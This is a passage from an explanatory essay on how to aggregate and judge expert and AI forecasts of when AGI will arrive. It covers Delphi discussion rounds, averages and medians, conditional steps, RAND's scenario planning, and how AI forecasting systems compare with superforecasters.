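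For AI, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. The investment managers took their test on office rents and then forecast office rents, but no question with a known answer closely resembles the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They add that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters.

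AI has progressed faster than most people expected, so test questions about the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 would also give the most weight to the most bullish experts, including those who are bullish about everything. Cooke's method seems most useful for intermediate steps, such as how well next year's models will handle month-long software projects.

### Discussion rounds

Experts in the MIT and Queensland Delphi study saw the group's answers, which can correct misunderstandings but can also make people's errors more alike. Spiro cites earlier studies in which people's predictions became less diverse, and less accurate as a group, after they saw what others had predicted.

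Discussion can make the average forecast less accurate even when it improves every expert's own forecast. To use invented numbers, suppose 25 experts are each typically off by 10 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, so their average is typically off by 4.8 years. If discussion reduces the individual error to 9 years but raises the correlation to 0.4, the average is typically off by 5.9 years. At that correlation, individual errors would have to fall by about a quarter to keep the average as accurate as before.

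Discussion doesn't always lead to agreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate. Organisers of Delphi studies can help readers by publishing the first-round answers as well as the last. They can also publish people's reasons for changing their minds, since a change prompted by a new fact deserves more trust than one prompted by seeing the group's median.

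### Averages, medians and bolder combinations

Even when errors are correlated, combining answers is usually better than trusting one person at random. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2014) uses this comparison to define a wise crowd and derives conditions under which a crowd is wise despite bias and dependence. Suppose two people forecast 2040 and 2060 for an event that happens in 2035. Their errors are 5 and 25 years, so their average squared error is 325. The average of their forecasts, 2050, is 15 years late, for a squared error of 225. By this measure, it is better on average than choosing one of the two forecasts at random, but worse than the 2040 forecast.

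The median is less sensitive than the mean to extreme answers, but both soon stop improving as the group grows. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) found that, in the data it analysed, methods of this type stopped improving after about 30 forecasters.

Averages can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that favours a path by four to one. Each now says 80%, so their average is 80%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the two ratios, get odds of 16 to one and say 94%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that averages are likely to be underconfident when forecasters use different information.

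Some analysts correct for this by moving the average further from 50%. That is risky with AI researchers, because if both people had relied on the same evidence, 80% would be right and the correction would count that evidence twice. To choose between 80% and 94%, we need to know what each person's answer is based on.

### Written reasons

Respondents' reasons give a reader some of the information needed to decide how much weight a survey deserves. If 200 people doubt current methods because models can't learn continuously, a reader can treat this as one argument instead of 200 votes and check whether models still have that limitation.

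The reasons behind an answer can also change what it means. In a survey published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group. But as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out, many of them expected an early win partly because the test's design favours AI, and thought it would mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the institute's full report also describes disagreement about what the milestone would mean.

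Fewer people may respond if they have to write reasons, because doing so takes time. Asking for reasons is often still worthwhile, since a few hundred extra answers add little.

### Splitting a path into steps

Survey authors can also ask for the chance of each step given the ones before it. Suppose AGI by 2040 through current methods requires companies to solve continual learning with known techniques by 2032. One respondent gives this first step an 80% chance and the rest of the path a 25% chance if it happens. Another gives 25% and then 80%. Both put the whole path at 20%, so a question about the whole path alone would get the same answer from each. But if companies do solve continual learning this way by 2032, the first respondent should raise their estimate to 25% and the second to 80%.

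With questions like these, a reader can see where people disagree and which events should change their minds. But the steps have to cover every route to AGI. If AGI could arrive through current methods without continual learning, multiplying the two numbers would give too low a probability. Long chains of steps can also give too low a probability, because respondents may forget that success at the early steps should usually make them more confident about the later ones.

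A conditional probability also doesn't measure the effect of a policy. Alexander (2026) explains this in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* with the example of elections and the economy. Similarly, the chance of AGI by 2035 might be higher if countries sign a treaty to slow AI down than if they don't, because governments are more likely to sign one when AGI looks close. That wouldn't mean that treaties speed up AI.

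### RAND's case for planning with scenarios

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around point estimates. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies. They consider specific predicted dates a weak signal, but the general shift towards earlier dates a strong one.

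In practice, this means separating policies that are useful on any timeline from those that depend on when AGI arrives. A government that hires people who can evaluate AI systems will benefit whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. They don't want these signs to trigger automatic responses, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable and policy changed little.

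A simple calculation supports their approach for many decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss if current methods reach AGI. It is worth buying at any probability above 10%, so a survey that moves a planner from 50% to 43% doesn't change the decision. But if the safeguard would prevent a $2.2 billion loss, it is worth buying only above about 45%, so the same survey reverses the decision, and scenarios alone can't settle it.

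The argument that timelines have clearly shortened is weaker than it looks. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all now give earlier dates, and they consider the evidence stronger because these methods are independent. But they later acknowledge that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. People using all three methods also saw the same AI models come out, so the agreement may be worth little more than one method's result.

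Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of the text, and caught wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist when they checked it. Some mistakes remain, such as the use of Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI for a result from Grace's survey, which used a stricter definition. The text also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts, but human writers have repeated that mistake too, and the case for planning with scenarios doesn't depend on it.

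### Could AI forecasters replace the panel?

An AI forecaster is usually a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that guides it through research and estimation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The forecaster read 212 sources and estimated 7% after five minutes, for $8. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A survey author could afford to put thousands of questions to such systems.

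The best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions used to test them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

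The institute warns that its superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment adds that many systems take the test repeatedly, so one may eventually win by luck. But a direct contest had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so adding the weaker systems made the team worse.

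Most of these tests cover events that people can check within months. Conditional questions are harder for AI. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, and that experts at the institute still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters in November 2026. Like people, AI forecasters have also misjudged AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

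Asking several AI systems may not help much either. Spiro compared three older models from different companies on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges on a different task were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

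Spiro's figure exaggerates how many mistakes the models share, because it includes luck. Two perfect forecasters who both give 70% to events that happen 70% of the time would have identical errors, and so a correlation of 1, without making any mistakes. The human figure of 0.1 to 0.3 may also come from a different calculation. Still, systems with similar training data and search results will tend to miss the same things. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that giving AI agents different evidence makes their errors less alike. A survey author could try this by giving one system the optimists' reasons and another the pessimists'.

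For now, AI forecasters look more useful for checking a panel than for replacing it. They can estimate the near-term steps of a path, and a large gap between their answers and the panel's would be a good reason to look for a misread question or a missing fact. Agreement would be less informative, especially if panel members had consulted the same systems before answering. Researchers at AI companies have also seen unpublished results that an outside system can't look up, which is one of the best reasons to survey them.
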